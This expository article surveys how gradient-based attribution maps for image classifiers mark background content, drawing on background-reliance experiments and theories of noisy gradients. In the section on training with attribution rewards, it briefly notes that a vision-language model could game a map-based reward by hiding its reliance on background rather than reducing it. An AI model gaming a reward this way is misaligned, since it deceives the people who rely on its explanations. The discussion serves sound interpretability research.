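# Separating what an image classifier uses from what it ignores in attribution maps

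## What attribution maps show, and how background can enter them

An attribution map scores each pixel of an image by its contribution to a chosen output of an image classifier. Researchers usually display the map as a heatmap over the image and use it to check whether a network that labels a photograph "boat" responded to the boat or to something else in the frame. Such maps often mark background, such as sky, grass or water. Sometimes the network relied on that background, but sometimes the background had no effect on the decision and the marks are a by-product of the method that produced the map. Several methods use optimisation to try to remove these by-products. Judging these methods requires a way to tell the two cases apart, which starts with what the network computes.

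### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one score per class. Most work on attribution maps concerns convolutional neural networks, which compute those scores in layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative values with zero. Pooling layers shrink the feature maps along the way, and a final layer combines what remains into the class scores. Studies often use VGG16, which has 16 layers of weights, and ResNet50, which has 50. The versions they use are usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

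Class scores can be any real numbers. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. If z_i is the score for class i, the probability of class c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_i) over all classes i. Scores of 4 for "boat", 2 for "car" and 1 for "dog" become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 3 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because the factor exp(3) cancels.

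### From the gradient to a map

The gradient gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the chosen output would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. One backpropagation pass through the network computes all these rates. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, mapped them by taking the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels at each pixel. They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters, and treated the deep network as approximately linear near the given image. The approximation holds only near that image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that a pixel can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero if the output has levelled off around the image.

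Sensitivity to a pixel also differs from the pixel's contribution to the score. For example, suppose a linear classifier computes its "boat" score from two pixels as y = 0.5·x₁ + 3·x₂. Pixel 1 lies on the hull and has brightness 0.8, while pixel 2 lies on dark water and has brightness 0.1. The gradient is (0.5, 3), so the water pixel appears six times as important as the hull pixel. Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value gives the map known as gradient times input, which here is (0.4, 0.3). The hull pixel contributes 0.4 and the water pixel 0.3, which add up to the score of 0.7.

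*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the gradient a local attribution, because it describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, and the product a global one, because it measures each input's effect against a baseline, here an input of zeros. If the water pixel had the value 0, it would score 0, however large its weight. What zero looks like depends on how the data were prepared. Simonyan and colleagues used zero-centred images, so zero meant the average training image for their network, whereas it means black in the two-pixel example.

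For a fixed image, a network of convolutions and ReLUs behaves like a linear function, even though it is not linear across all images. The image determines whether each ReLU passes its value on or blocks it, so every layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, use this to show that gradient times input adds up to the score in a ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that layers normally add. Sarpong and Commey limit this property to linear functions, which is stricter than necessary. With bias terms, part of the score comes from the constants and cannot be attributed to any pixel.

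### Which output the map explains

Whether a pixel has "no effect on the output" depends on which output one means. Simonyan and colleagues and Ruiz and colleagues both use the class score before softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show how much the choice can matter. By their formula, the gradient of the "boat" probability equals the probability of "boat" times the difference between the gradient of the "boat" score and the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the class scores. If a sky pixel raises every class score at the same rate, that difference is zero, and the pixel has no influence on the probability. A map computed from the "boat" score alone would still mark that pixel, possibly strongly.

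*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an experiment with Grad-CAM, a method that weights a late layer's feature maps by their average gradients to produce a coarse heatmap. The experimenters added the same quantity to every class score in a network, and made that quantity depend strongly on one corner of the final pooling layer. This left all the probabilities unchanged. Heatmaps meant to locate a soccer ball became badly distorted when computed from the scores, but did not change when computed from the probabilities. The altered network is artificial, but the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not penalise a milder version of the same shift.

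*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows why the probability is the safer choice here. A Grad-CAM map computed from the probability equals a weighted sum of differences between the target class's score map and those of the other classes, so whatever all the classes share cancels. However, the probability's gradients shrink towards zero as the network approaches certainty, so Lerma and Lucas, who generally prefer probabilities, allow that Grad-CAM may do better with scores.

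### Discriminative content, nuisance content and background

Discriminative content is input content that raises or lowers the output for the chosen class. Ruiz and colleagues show a picture of a dog and a cat in which the dog's pixels count towards the label "dog" and the cat's pixels count against it, so both animals are discriminative. Nuisance content is input content that the network may encode in its layers but that has no net effect on the chosen output. For example, a patch of grass has no net effect if some of its pixels raise the score and the others lower it by the same total, even though each pixel has an effect.

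Background is the image area outside the labelled object, whether or not the network uses it. It can contain both discriminative and nuisance content.

"Nuisance" has another sense in the theory of learned representations. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) call a variable a nuisance for a task if it affects the image but is statistically independent of the label, as an object's position or rotation may be. Their definition depends only on the data, whereas the one Ruiz and colleagues use concerns a particular network's output.

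Image content can be informative for the task but irrelevant to the network, or the reverse. Water is good evidence of whether a photograph shows a boat, but it is nuisance content for a network that ignores it. *Information Dropout* (2016) warns that flexible models often fit accidental correlations in the training set between the label and factors irrelevant to it. Such a factor is a nuisance to the task but discriminative for the network. An attribution map is supposed to describe the network, so it should distinguish discriminative content from nuisance content by the effect on the network's output.

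### Four things a background pixel can be to a network

| Role of the pixel | Example | Does changing that pixel alone change the output? | Should a faithful map score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | A pixel in the gap between two filter positions | No | No |
| Encoded and later dropped | Grass texture that early filters respond to and later layers discard | No, though values inside the network change | No |
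| Used as evidence | Water for "boat" | Yes | Yes, as positive or negative |
| Used to subtract noise from another pixel | A patch of wall that reveals how bright the lighting is | Yes | Yes, if the map is to describe the network's computation |

It is uncontroversial that a pixel the network never encodes should score zero. Sarpong and Commey list among the field's standard axioms that an input scores zero if the function does not depend on it. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) observe in *Restricting the Flow* that some layers inside networks do ignore parts of their input, namely pooling layers and convolutions that move in steps of more than one position.

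Content that enters the network and then disappears is probably far more common. Achille and Soatto prove that, in a simple chain of layers whose last layer keeps everything relevant to the label, that last layer is less sensitive to nuisances than the layers before it. Nuisances can therefore be present in early layers and fade in later ones. According to *Information Dropout*, however, even the top layers of deep networks may still depend on nuisances that are easy to ignore. The final weights can cancel this dependence before it reaches the output.

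*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) suggests grass for cows and road for cars as examples of background that serves as evidence. Experiments have found that real classifiers rely on cues like these heavily enough that nobody can assume a marked background is a mistake.

Attribution is harder to interpret when a pixel helps to cancel noise. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with two features, where X₁ equals the target minus X₂, and X₂ is unrelated to the target. The best linear model adds the two features, which cancels X₂ and leaves the target. Changing X₂ alone changes the output by the same amount, but changing X₂ at its source, so that X₁ shifts as well, leaves the output unchanged. Haufe and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning.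 It is still fairly clear that a faithful map of the function the network computes should score the pixel, because its weight is non-zero. That score does not mean that the background predicts the label.

### Faithful maps and clear maps

Faithfulness is how well a map agrees with what the network computes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, states that an explanation should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Clarity is how sharp and easy to read the map is, whether or not it is faithful. Erasing the background from a map nearly always makes it clearer, but makes it more faithful only if the network had ignored that background.

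We can't tell which of these has happened just by looking at the map. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a locomotive whose attribution map highlights the train tracks. The map may be inaccurate, or the network may really rely on the tracks, and there is no ground truth to check against.

An attribution map can look clear and still badly misrepresent what the network uses. Schulz and colleagues replaced a growing share of a network's weights with random numbers and recomputed the maps. Guided backpropagation, which lets only positive signals through on the backward pass, tends to trace crisp edges. Its maps stayed similar even after much of the network had become random. A map that barely depends on the weights can show little about what they compute.

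A tightly focused map can also leave out context that the network needs. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with its variant Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little of the area around it, while the Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers. Across 200 test images, the broader maps were more faithful on every measure. When the experimenters kept only the region that Grad-CAM++ had marked, the network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average. This result comes from one small network on one task, so it does not show that broad maps are better in general.

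Agreement with human expectation, which many researchers call plausibility, is no safer a guide. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and, in some versions, made the type of background predict the label. They then trained networks with penalties that pushed the attribution maps towards the outline of the clothing. On average, the penalties raised measured plausibility by up to 14 percentage points and accuracy by at most 1.6 points. More plausible maps did not reliably score higher on faithfulness.

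Researchers mostly compare attribution methods using three scores. For the insertion score, the evaluator starts with a blurred copy of the image, restores its pixels from highest-scored to lowest, and measures the area under the curve of the class probability, so a high value is good. For the deletion score, the evaluator sets pixels of the original image to zero in the same order and measures the same area, so a low value is good. The bounding-box share is the fraction of the top-scored pixels that fall inside the box around the object, where the number of pixels counted equals the number in the box.

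Petsiuk and colleagues proposed insertion and deletion to judge maps by the network's own response, though the result depends partly on what replaces the missing pixels. Both scores track the probability, even when the map explains the score before softmax, as it does in Ruiz and colleagues' work. Schulz and colleagues introduced the bounding-box share on ImageNet pictures whose boxes cover less than a third of the image, where a random map scores 0.167. That score depends on where annotators drew the box, so a map loses points for marking the road around a car, even if the network did use the road to predict "car".

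## How far image classifiers depend on the background

Experimenters can test whether a classifier uses the background by changing the background and seeing how the prediction changes, which requires no attribution map. Experiments that removed objects, swapped backgrounds and added noise found that the classifiers tested generally did use the background. How much they used it varies with the network, the class and what replaces the original background.

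### Learning from backgrounds alone

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) tested whether a network could learn to classify photographs with the objects blacked out. They covered every annotated object box in ImageNet photographs with black and discarded training images in which the object took up more than half the frame. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on the remaining 289,031 images. On test images with the same black boxes, it picked the right class out of 1,000 in 14.4% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

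With the classes merged into 127 broader ones, the network classified 41.7% of images correctly from the background alone, while human volunteers managed 18.4%. When only the box around the object was visible, the volunteers did better, with 81.3% correct against the network's 75.3%, although they judged only 256 images.

Backgrounds contain more information than an ordinary network uses. When Zhu and colleagues trained AlexNet on whole photographs, it classified only 3.8% of the blacked-out images correctly. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, covered the objects with white patches and found similarly low accuracy for newer networks, from 0.9% for a small ResNet to 5.9% for the most accurate network they list. So these networks can seldom identify the right one of 1,000 classes from the background alone. The background could still change the prediction when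 the object is visible, and testing that requires images in which only the object's surroundings are changed.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, including dog, insect, vehicle and fish, to create ImageNet-9, which has 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. They then altered the images to separate objects from their backgrounds. For background-only versions, they removed the box around the object and filled the hole with black or with a repeated strip of the surrounding scene. For mixed versions, they used an automatic segmentation algorithm to cut out the object along its outline, then pasted it onto the background of another photograph. Mixed-Same uses a background from the same class, so a fish still appears in a setting typical of fish pictures. In Mixed-Rand, the background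 comes from a randomly chosen class and is therefore unrelated to the label.

Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached roughly 40% to 50% accuracy, both on background-only images and on the unmodified photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of this success may come from the hole left where the object was removed, because its size is a clue to the class. A network trained only on cut-out objects on black still scored about 23% on the background-only images.

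The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Mixed-Same is the reference because pasting an object onto a new background lowers accuracy in itself. For example, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, so its background gap is 6 points. Comparing the originals with Mixed-Rand would overstate the effect of the background, because 14 of the 20 points lost are also lost when the new background suits the class. Rough edges around the cut-outs are a likely reason for that loss.

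Xiao and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on a larger version of the nine-class set. For ResNet50, which was trained both ways, the gaps were 6.0 and 14.3 points. ImageNet's finer classes and greater size, which they suspected as causes, explained little of the difference. Training on 144 fine classes instead of nine broad ones narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images barely changed it.

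Random backgrounds also mislead the network much less than the worst ones do. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find some background that made the network predict the background's class. They searched many candidate backgrounds to find these, so the figure is a poor guide to typical photographs. The most misleading insect background fooled the network on 52% of objects that were not insects, but few others fooled it nearly as often.

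They also estimated that a network needs the background for about 35% of images, counting those it classified correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly when the same object had a random background. This probably overstates the need. The network scored 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of the fall occurred even when the new background came from the same class. A random background can also mislead the network, not just withhold evidence it needs.

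More accurate networks are better at using backgrounds but depend on them less. Xiao and colleagues and Sehwag and colleagues, who tested 32 networks, both found that more accurate networks classified more background-only images correctly but were also more robust to replaced backgrounds. Both can be true because a network can use information in the background well and still recognise the object without it. For such a network, a positive attribution score for the background may be correct even if removing the background doesn't change the predicted class.

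### Adding noise to the object or to its surroundings

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds always leaves some doubt about whether artefacts affected the result. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) left every object in its own photograph and added random noise to either the object or the background. Its dataset, RIVAL10, holds about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with object outlines drawn by crowd workers. The study used seven noise strengths and repeated each test ten times per image.

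They summarised the results as relative foreground sensitivity. If a_bg is the accuracy with noise in the background, a_fg the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā the mean of the two, then

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that mean, so networks that tolerate noise to different degrees can be compared. Suppose a network scores 90% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. The mean is 75%, and two accuracies with that mean can differ by at most 50 points. The actual difference is 30 points, so the RFS is 0.6. A negative value would mean that background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does.

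On average, the networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background, but how they were trained made a large difference. ResNets with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny harmful changes to its input, had the lowest RFS. This was surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on the background to weakness against such changes. Contrastive training, in which a network learns to match related images or images with captions, also lowered the RFS. Sensitivity also varied by class, and for ships, many networks lost more from noise in the surroundings than on the ship itself.

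Noise is an imperfect test because it adds texture as well as hiding content. A noisy sky might cause errors in a network that ignores a clean one. However, Moayeri and colleagues also replaced the background with plain grey, and adversarially trained ResNets were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy.

They then computed Grad-CAM maps and measured how well the highlighted regions overlapped with the objects. The average overlap was similar across networks, even though their RFS differed widely. The maps helped in individual cases, for example by highlighting water in pictures of ships. But comparing the networks by this overlap would have missed most of the difference in how they used the background.

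### What newer measurements add

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and hybrids. Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and used half of the classifiers to find the pairing that lowered accuracy most. Li then tested this pairing on the other half, using new photographs. Li excluded six of these 20 classifiers because their predictions changed too much when objects were merely pasted back onto their own backgrounds. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hard one. All 14 lost accuracy, and those least accurate on ImageNet tended to lose the most.

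Airplanes on building backgrounds and trucks on sea backgrounds produced the largest losses. Trucks rarely appear at sea, but 37% of the airplane photographs in Li's source collection also contain a building, so rarity is a poor explanation for the airplane result. Buildings may hurt because they add clutter or resemble other classes, which would make them discriminative content even though they cannot substitute for the airplane.

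Models trained on images and captions also show a gap. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares several image encoders by training a simple linear classifier on their features. It reports that accuracy fell from 89.4% on Mixed-Same to 77.3% on Mixed-Rand with InfoNCE and 78.4% with SigLIP, two common training methods. These gaps of 12 and 11 points are near the top of the range that Xiao and colleagues found for ImageNet networks. However, the linear classifier learned from ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs, which may have increased the reliance on backgrounds.

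Other results suggest that dependence on the background varies more with the class than with the model. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds. Classes that lost accuracy with one version mostly lost it with the others, although there were exceptions, including one class that lost about 20% of its accuracy with one version and 80% with another.

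Some classifiers depend on the background because of how they compute a score. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to reconstruct a picture under each candidate label, then picks the label with the smallest error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) points out that this error is summed over all pixels, so a large background can dominate it whatever the object looks like.

Even a finding that the background has no effect depends on the change the experimenter tried. *DECAF* (You, 2026) examines 72 models on ImageNet-9 using pairs of images that show the same object against different backgrounds, gradually revealing both images from a shared blur. If the complete images receive different scores, an earlier score difference in the same direction counts as evidence, and one in the opposite direction counts as contradiction. If the complete images receive nearly equal scores,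 any earlier difference counts as fragility.

Some models barely reacted to a complete background swap but did react to other kinds of background corruption. Fragility identified these cases well, ranking the sensitive pair above the insensitive one in about 88% of comparisons. Revealing each image patch by patch, instead of sharpening the whole image at once, raised the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence hardly changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. A strong reaction to a partly hidden background can therefore come from the hiding itself, which matters for any attribution method that covers parts of an image.

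Vision transformers raise another difficulty because self-attention moves information between patches. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) computed class scores separately for each position in a network's final layers. In two transformers, positions over the background predicted the object's class about 90% of the time. That share fell steeply when the object was covered, so much of the evidence at those positions had apparently come from the object. A coarse map built from a transformer's late layers could therefore highlight a patch of sky that holds information about the bird beside it.

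### Shortcut or legitimate evidence

Researchers disagree about whether a classifier should use the background. In one view, the object determines the label and everything else is incidental. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels by whether the background is grass or sand. It does well until the image shows a cow on a beach. Sehwag and colleagues likewise treat it as a basic requirement that a prediction should stay the same when the background changes.

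Classifiers that use the background as a shortcut can fail badly. Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet50 on images from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water or land, using only waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. They then tested it on all four combinations of bird and background, and its accuracy on the worst one was 33.4%.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to calling every such correlation spurious. The background can help identify an animal that is half hidden or whose species is hard to tell from its looks alone. Some fungi grow only in particular surroundings, so those surroundings are evidence of the species. When they cropped photographs of fungi to the mushroom, the accuracy of a fine-tuned convolutional network fell from 47.6% to 45.0%, and that of BioCLIP, a model for biological images, fell from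 18.6% to 13.6%. Crude cropping may account for part of the loss. They also cite Taesiri and colleagues, who found that a classifier trained on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong.

Much of the disagreement over whether a classifier should use the background depends on where people will use the classifier. Grass is good evidence for cows in farm photographs but poor evidence in generated pictures, where any animal can appear anywhere. The disagreement also depends on how recognizable the object is without its background. Xiao and colleagues, whose work did much to establish the problem, accept that people use context too and may need it when an object is blurred. People have to decide whether using the grass is acceptable, and an attribution map can only help by marking the grass when the network used it.

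### Keeping context that helps

Janouskova and colleagues try to keep the benefits of context without its risks by classifying each image twice, with and without the object's surroundings. An object detector proposes boxes and scores each one by how much it looks like a complete object. The classifier labels the contents of each box, and the method keeps the box with the highest product of object score and classifier confidence. It then multiplies the classifier's confidence on the whole image by the detector's highest object score, and uses the label from whichever of the two products is larger.

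Cropping alone has mixed effects. It raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from 10.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text, improved from 60.9% to 64.6% on the same set but dropped from 82.1% to 77.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Combining the crop with the whole image brought SigLIP2 to 65.9% on ImageNet-A and 82.4% on ordinary ImageNet, better than the whole image alone on both.

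Some of these gains come from enlarging the object rather than removing a misleading background, because a crop does both. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions, cropping to the detected box raised ConvNeXt's accuracy from 25.7% to 39.3%. Cropping to the centre of the image, which needs no detector, reached 37.5%. On ImageNet-A the centre crop reached only 13.8%, so locating the object mattered more there.

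### Training a classifier to ignore the background

The most direct way to stop a network from relying on the background is to train it on images whose backgrounds don't help predict the class. Xiao and colleagues did this by training a ResNet50 on Mixed-Rand, where a dog is as likely to appear on a fish's background as on a dog's. The table compares this network with the same architecture trained on the original photographs and on Mixed-Same.

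| Test images | Trained on original photographs | Trained on Mixed-Same | Trained on Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Mixed-Same | 73.8% | 74.4% | 71.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | 53.6% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| Background only (hole tiled over) | 40.5% | 41.6% | 14.6% |

Training on random backgrounds shrank the gap from 20 points to almost nothing. The network also did little better than chance on backgrounds alone, so it had learned hardly anything from them. Its accuracy on the original photographs fell by about 13 points. Most of that drop seems to come from training on pasted images rather than from ignoring backgrounds, because the network trained on Mixed-Same lost 11 points on the same photographs and still relied on backgrounds.

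Roder and Schweighofer automate this kind of training. They label a few hundred images on a coarse grid as object or background and train a small detector on those labels. The detector separates objects from their backgrounds in the rest of the training set, and an image generator fills in the holes the objects leave. While training the classifier, they resize, shift and rotate each object and place it on a randomly chosen background.

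This raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds combination to 13 points above the next best method's 79.1% when the training images contained only the usual combinations of bird and background. Replacing the generator with a simpler filling, such as the image's average colour, lowered accuracy by only a few points. Failing to remove the whole bird did much more harm, presumably because the parts left in the background still indicated the class.

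Large pretrained models are not a guaranteed way around such training. Roder and Schweighofer found that CLIP, used without further training, had 31.5% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background in Waterbirds. Its overall accuracy was only 60% on a choice between two classes, so it may simply have been poor at identifying which species count as waterbirds. On pictures of dogs in generated scenes, its accuracy on the worst combination never fell below 79.6%.

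If training changes what a network uses, its attribution maps should change too. Xiao and colleagues show gradient-based maps for two images, and the maps for the network trained on random backgrounds highlight more of the object than those for the network trained on the original images. Two images are weak evidence about the maps, but the accuracy figures make the change believable because they show separately that the network trained on random backgrounds had stopped using the background.

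### Training on the attribution map itself

Another approach leaves the images unchanged and rewards the model when its attribution falls on the right region. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words. For 8,080 images, a box marks the region that matters for the question. The method maps how much each image patch contributes to the answer, then divides the total inside the box by the total over the whole image. During training, the model receives this fraction as a reward, along with rewards for a correct answer and for following the required format.

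This only works as intended if the map is faithful. A model can get the reward by using the background less, or by changing its internal computations so that the map shows less of the background while the answer still depends on it. Dembinsky and colleagues tested penalties that did not reliably improve faithfulness, which suggests that the second is a real risk. The approach also assumes that the box contains everything the model should use, which is what the two sides of the dispute over context disagree about.

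Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their maps may not be the most faithful. To limit computation during training, they count only the direct contribution of each patch, leaving out effects that pass through other parts of the model, and discard negative contributions. Their maps did better than six alternatives in deletion tests, but results in insertion tests were mixed. These tests evaluate the maps before the model is trained with the reward, and a map can become less reliable once a model is trained to score well on it. Changing the background after training and checking whether the model's answers change would show whether its reliance on the background had fallen.

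## Why content the network discards still appears in gradient maps

Gradient maps often mark parts of an image that barely affect the prediction, even though backpropagation computes the derivatives exactly. This happens partly because features can cancel in the score without cancelling at each pixel. Researchers disagree about the rest of the explanation, especially about whether scattered marks are a flaw in the map or accurately reflect messy computation in the network.

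### The linear form of a ReLU network

Ruiz and colleagues show layer by layer why a ReLU network acts linearly on a fixed image, starting with a network without bias terms. Let h₀ be the pixel values x, and let W_l be the weight matrix of layer l, with one row per unit. The layer computes W_l h_{l−1}, and the ReLU then sets the negative entries to zero. Setting the rows of W_l that produce those negative entries to zero gives the same result. If Ŵ_l is the matrix with its inactive rows set to zero, then h_l = Ŵ_l h_{l−1}, and the formula no longer contains a ReLU. Applying this to every layer gives

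y = wᵀ Ŵ_L … Ŵ₂ Ŵ₁ x,

where w holds the weights that turn the last layer's features into the class score. Everything in front of x multiplies out to one number per pixel. A small enough change to the image leaves the same rows active (unless some unit sits exactly at zero), so these numbers form the gradient of the score.

A convolution fits the same scheme because it is a matrix multiplication in which many rows repeat the same filter weights. Bias terms add a constant for each layer. The score then equals the gradient times the pixels, plus the sum over layers of each bias times the score's derivative with respect to that bias.

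Many newer networks use attention or smooth activation functions, so this equality does not hold for them. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, note that such a network's score is still an image-dependent matrix applied to the image. The gradient then contains extra terms because the matrix varies smoothly with the image. *The Neural Echo* (2026) instead takes the tangent to the network at the given image, so the matrix is again the gradient and the remainder goes into an offset.

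### How cancelled features leave marks

Ruiz and colleagues argue that maps are noisy because the product Ŵ_L … Ŵ₁ computes all the features in the last layer, including those with no bearing on the class. This is only partly right, because the final weights w multiply that product before it reaches the map and can remove a feature completely. They do so only if the features cancel at every pixel. Features that cancel only in total still appear in the map.

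Take a tiny boat classifier with three pixels: the hull with brightness 0.8, a wave crest with 0.6 and a trough with 0.3. Its first layer has four units:

| Unit | Value before ReLU | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.8 | 2 |
| Crest minus trough | 0.3 | 1 |
| Trough minus crest | −0.3 | 5 |
| Trough | 0.3 | −1 |

The ReLU switches off the third unit, so its row drops out of the gradient. The score is 1.6 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.6, because the contributions of the two features computed from the water cancel. The weighted sum of the active rows gives a gradient of (2, 1, −2), and multiplying by the pixels gives (1.6, 0.6, −0.6). Doubling the brightness of all the water would leave the score at 1.6. Yet in the gradient times input map, both water pixels have more than a third of the hull's magnitude, and in the plain gradient map the trough looks as important as the hull.

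These marks are correct for single pixels, since brightening only the crest would raise the "boat" score. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that the water as a whole contributed to that score.

If the network had computed the same water feature twice and given the copies opposite weights, their derivatives would also have cancelled, and the water would not have appeared in the gradient map. A feature that a later ReLU blocks entirely does not appear either. So a network can encode the background without its gradient map showing it. The background does appear when the cancelling features depend on the pixels in different ways, or when a later layer weakens a feature without removing it.

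A bias term can also cancel a feature's contribution to the score without changing its gradient. Suppose a unit measures sky brightness, which is 0.5 in every training image, and the bias in the next layer subtracts 0.5. The sky then adds nothing to the score on any training image, but the derivative of the score with respect to sky brightness is still 1.

### Competing explanations of noisy maps

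Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with high values scattered over both object and background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) discuss several possible causes in *SmoothGrad*. The scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision. The class score may have saturated, so that an important feature has a small derivative. Or the derivatives may fluctuate so sharply that their values at the exact image mean little.

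Saturation can explain why an important object looks faint, but not why unimportant background has large derivatives. It could still make the background look more prominent, because a heatmap's colours are relative.

For the third possibility, Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from a photograph to a noisy copy that looked identical. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel changed greatly. So they proposed averaging the gradient maps of many noisy copies, which gave cleaner maps. They called their explanation a conjecture and acknowledged that averaging might work for other reasons. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average estimates the gradient of a noise-smoothed model, which is a different function from the network.

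Depth could make the derivatives more erratic. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) describes the gradient as a sum over all paths of active units between input and output. In a network with random initial weights, a typical image activates half the units in each layer, and two typical images both activate only a quarter. The correlation between their gradients therefore halves with every layer and is about 0.001 after ten layers. It falls much more slowly in residual networks such as ResNet50, where shortcuts carry a layer's input past it. The analysis covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. Near-identical copies of one photograph should also share far more active units than two typical images.

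Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) object in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that researchers had built methods on these hypotheses without testing them rigorously. They propose instead that the noise arises because irrelevant features have positive values and so pass through the ReLUs. A pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if a chain of active units connects it to the score, and a network that filtered out the background early would break every chain from the background pixels.

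This explains how background can have a gradient, but not why the gradient is sometimes large. Kim and colleagues attribute the large values to accumulation. They traced the gradient backwards through Inception V4, a deep convolutional network, for a picture of a lighter on a plain background. The background values were small in the late layers and grew through repeated multiplication on the way to the pixels.

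### A patch with no information about the class

Kim and colleagues tested whether gradient maps can mark irrelevant content by adding some to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image with the same 10-by-10 patch of random values, then trained a small convolutional network. It reached 73.1% test accuracy, compared with 74.6% without the patch. The patch was identical in every image, so it could not help the network tell the classes apart, but the gradients inside it were still non-zero across the test images. Kim and colleagues looked only at the inner 8 by 8 pixels because the first layer's filters also cover real image content near the patch's edge.

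The experiment shows that a non-zero gradient doesn't imply information about the class. The paper concludes that gradient maps can be untruthful, but the network may well be sensitive to the patch, in which case it is correct for the map to mark it. The patch never varied during training, so the network wasn't trained to ignore changes there. The filters that detect edges in the rest of the image also respond inside the patch, and later biases can offset a response that never varies. Replacing the patch at test time and measuring the change in the class scores would show how much this sensitivity matters.

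Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, give a theoretical reason to expect real sensitivity. They study two-layer fully connected networks in which only the first layer is trained. If the training data never vary in some direction, the first-layer weights in that direction stay at their random initial values. If there are ℓ such directions among d input dimensions, and k of the m hidden units are active for the image, then with high probability the part of the gradient in those directions has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)). When ℓ is large enough, a small change in those directions can flip the predicted label.

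A fixed patch creates such directions because the only change within it that is consistent with the training data is making the whole pattern stronger or weaker. The theorem does not cover Kim and colleagues' network, because its convolutional filters also learn from the rest of the image. The problem probably extends beyond artificial patches. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, so natural images also barely vary in most directions.

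### Content that belongs to other images

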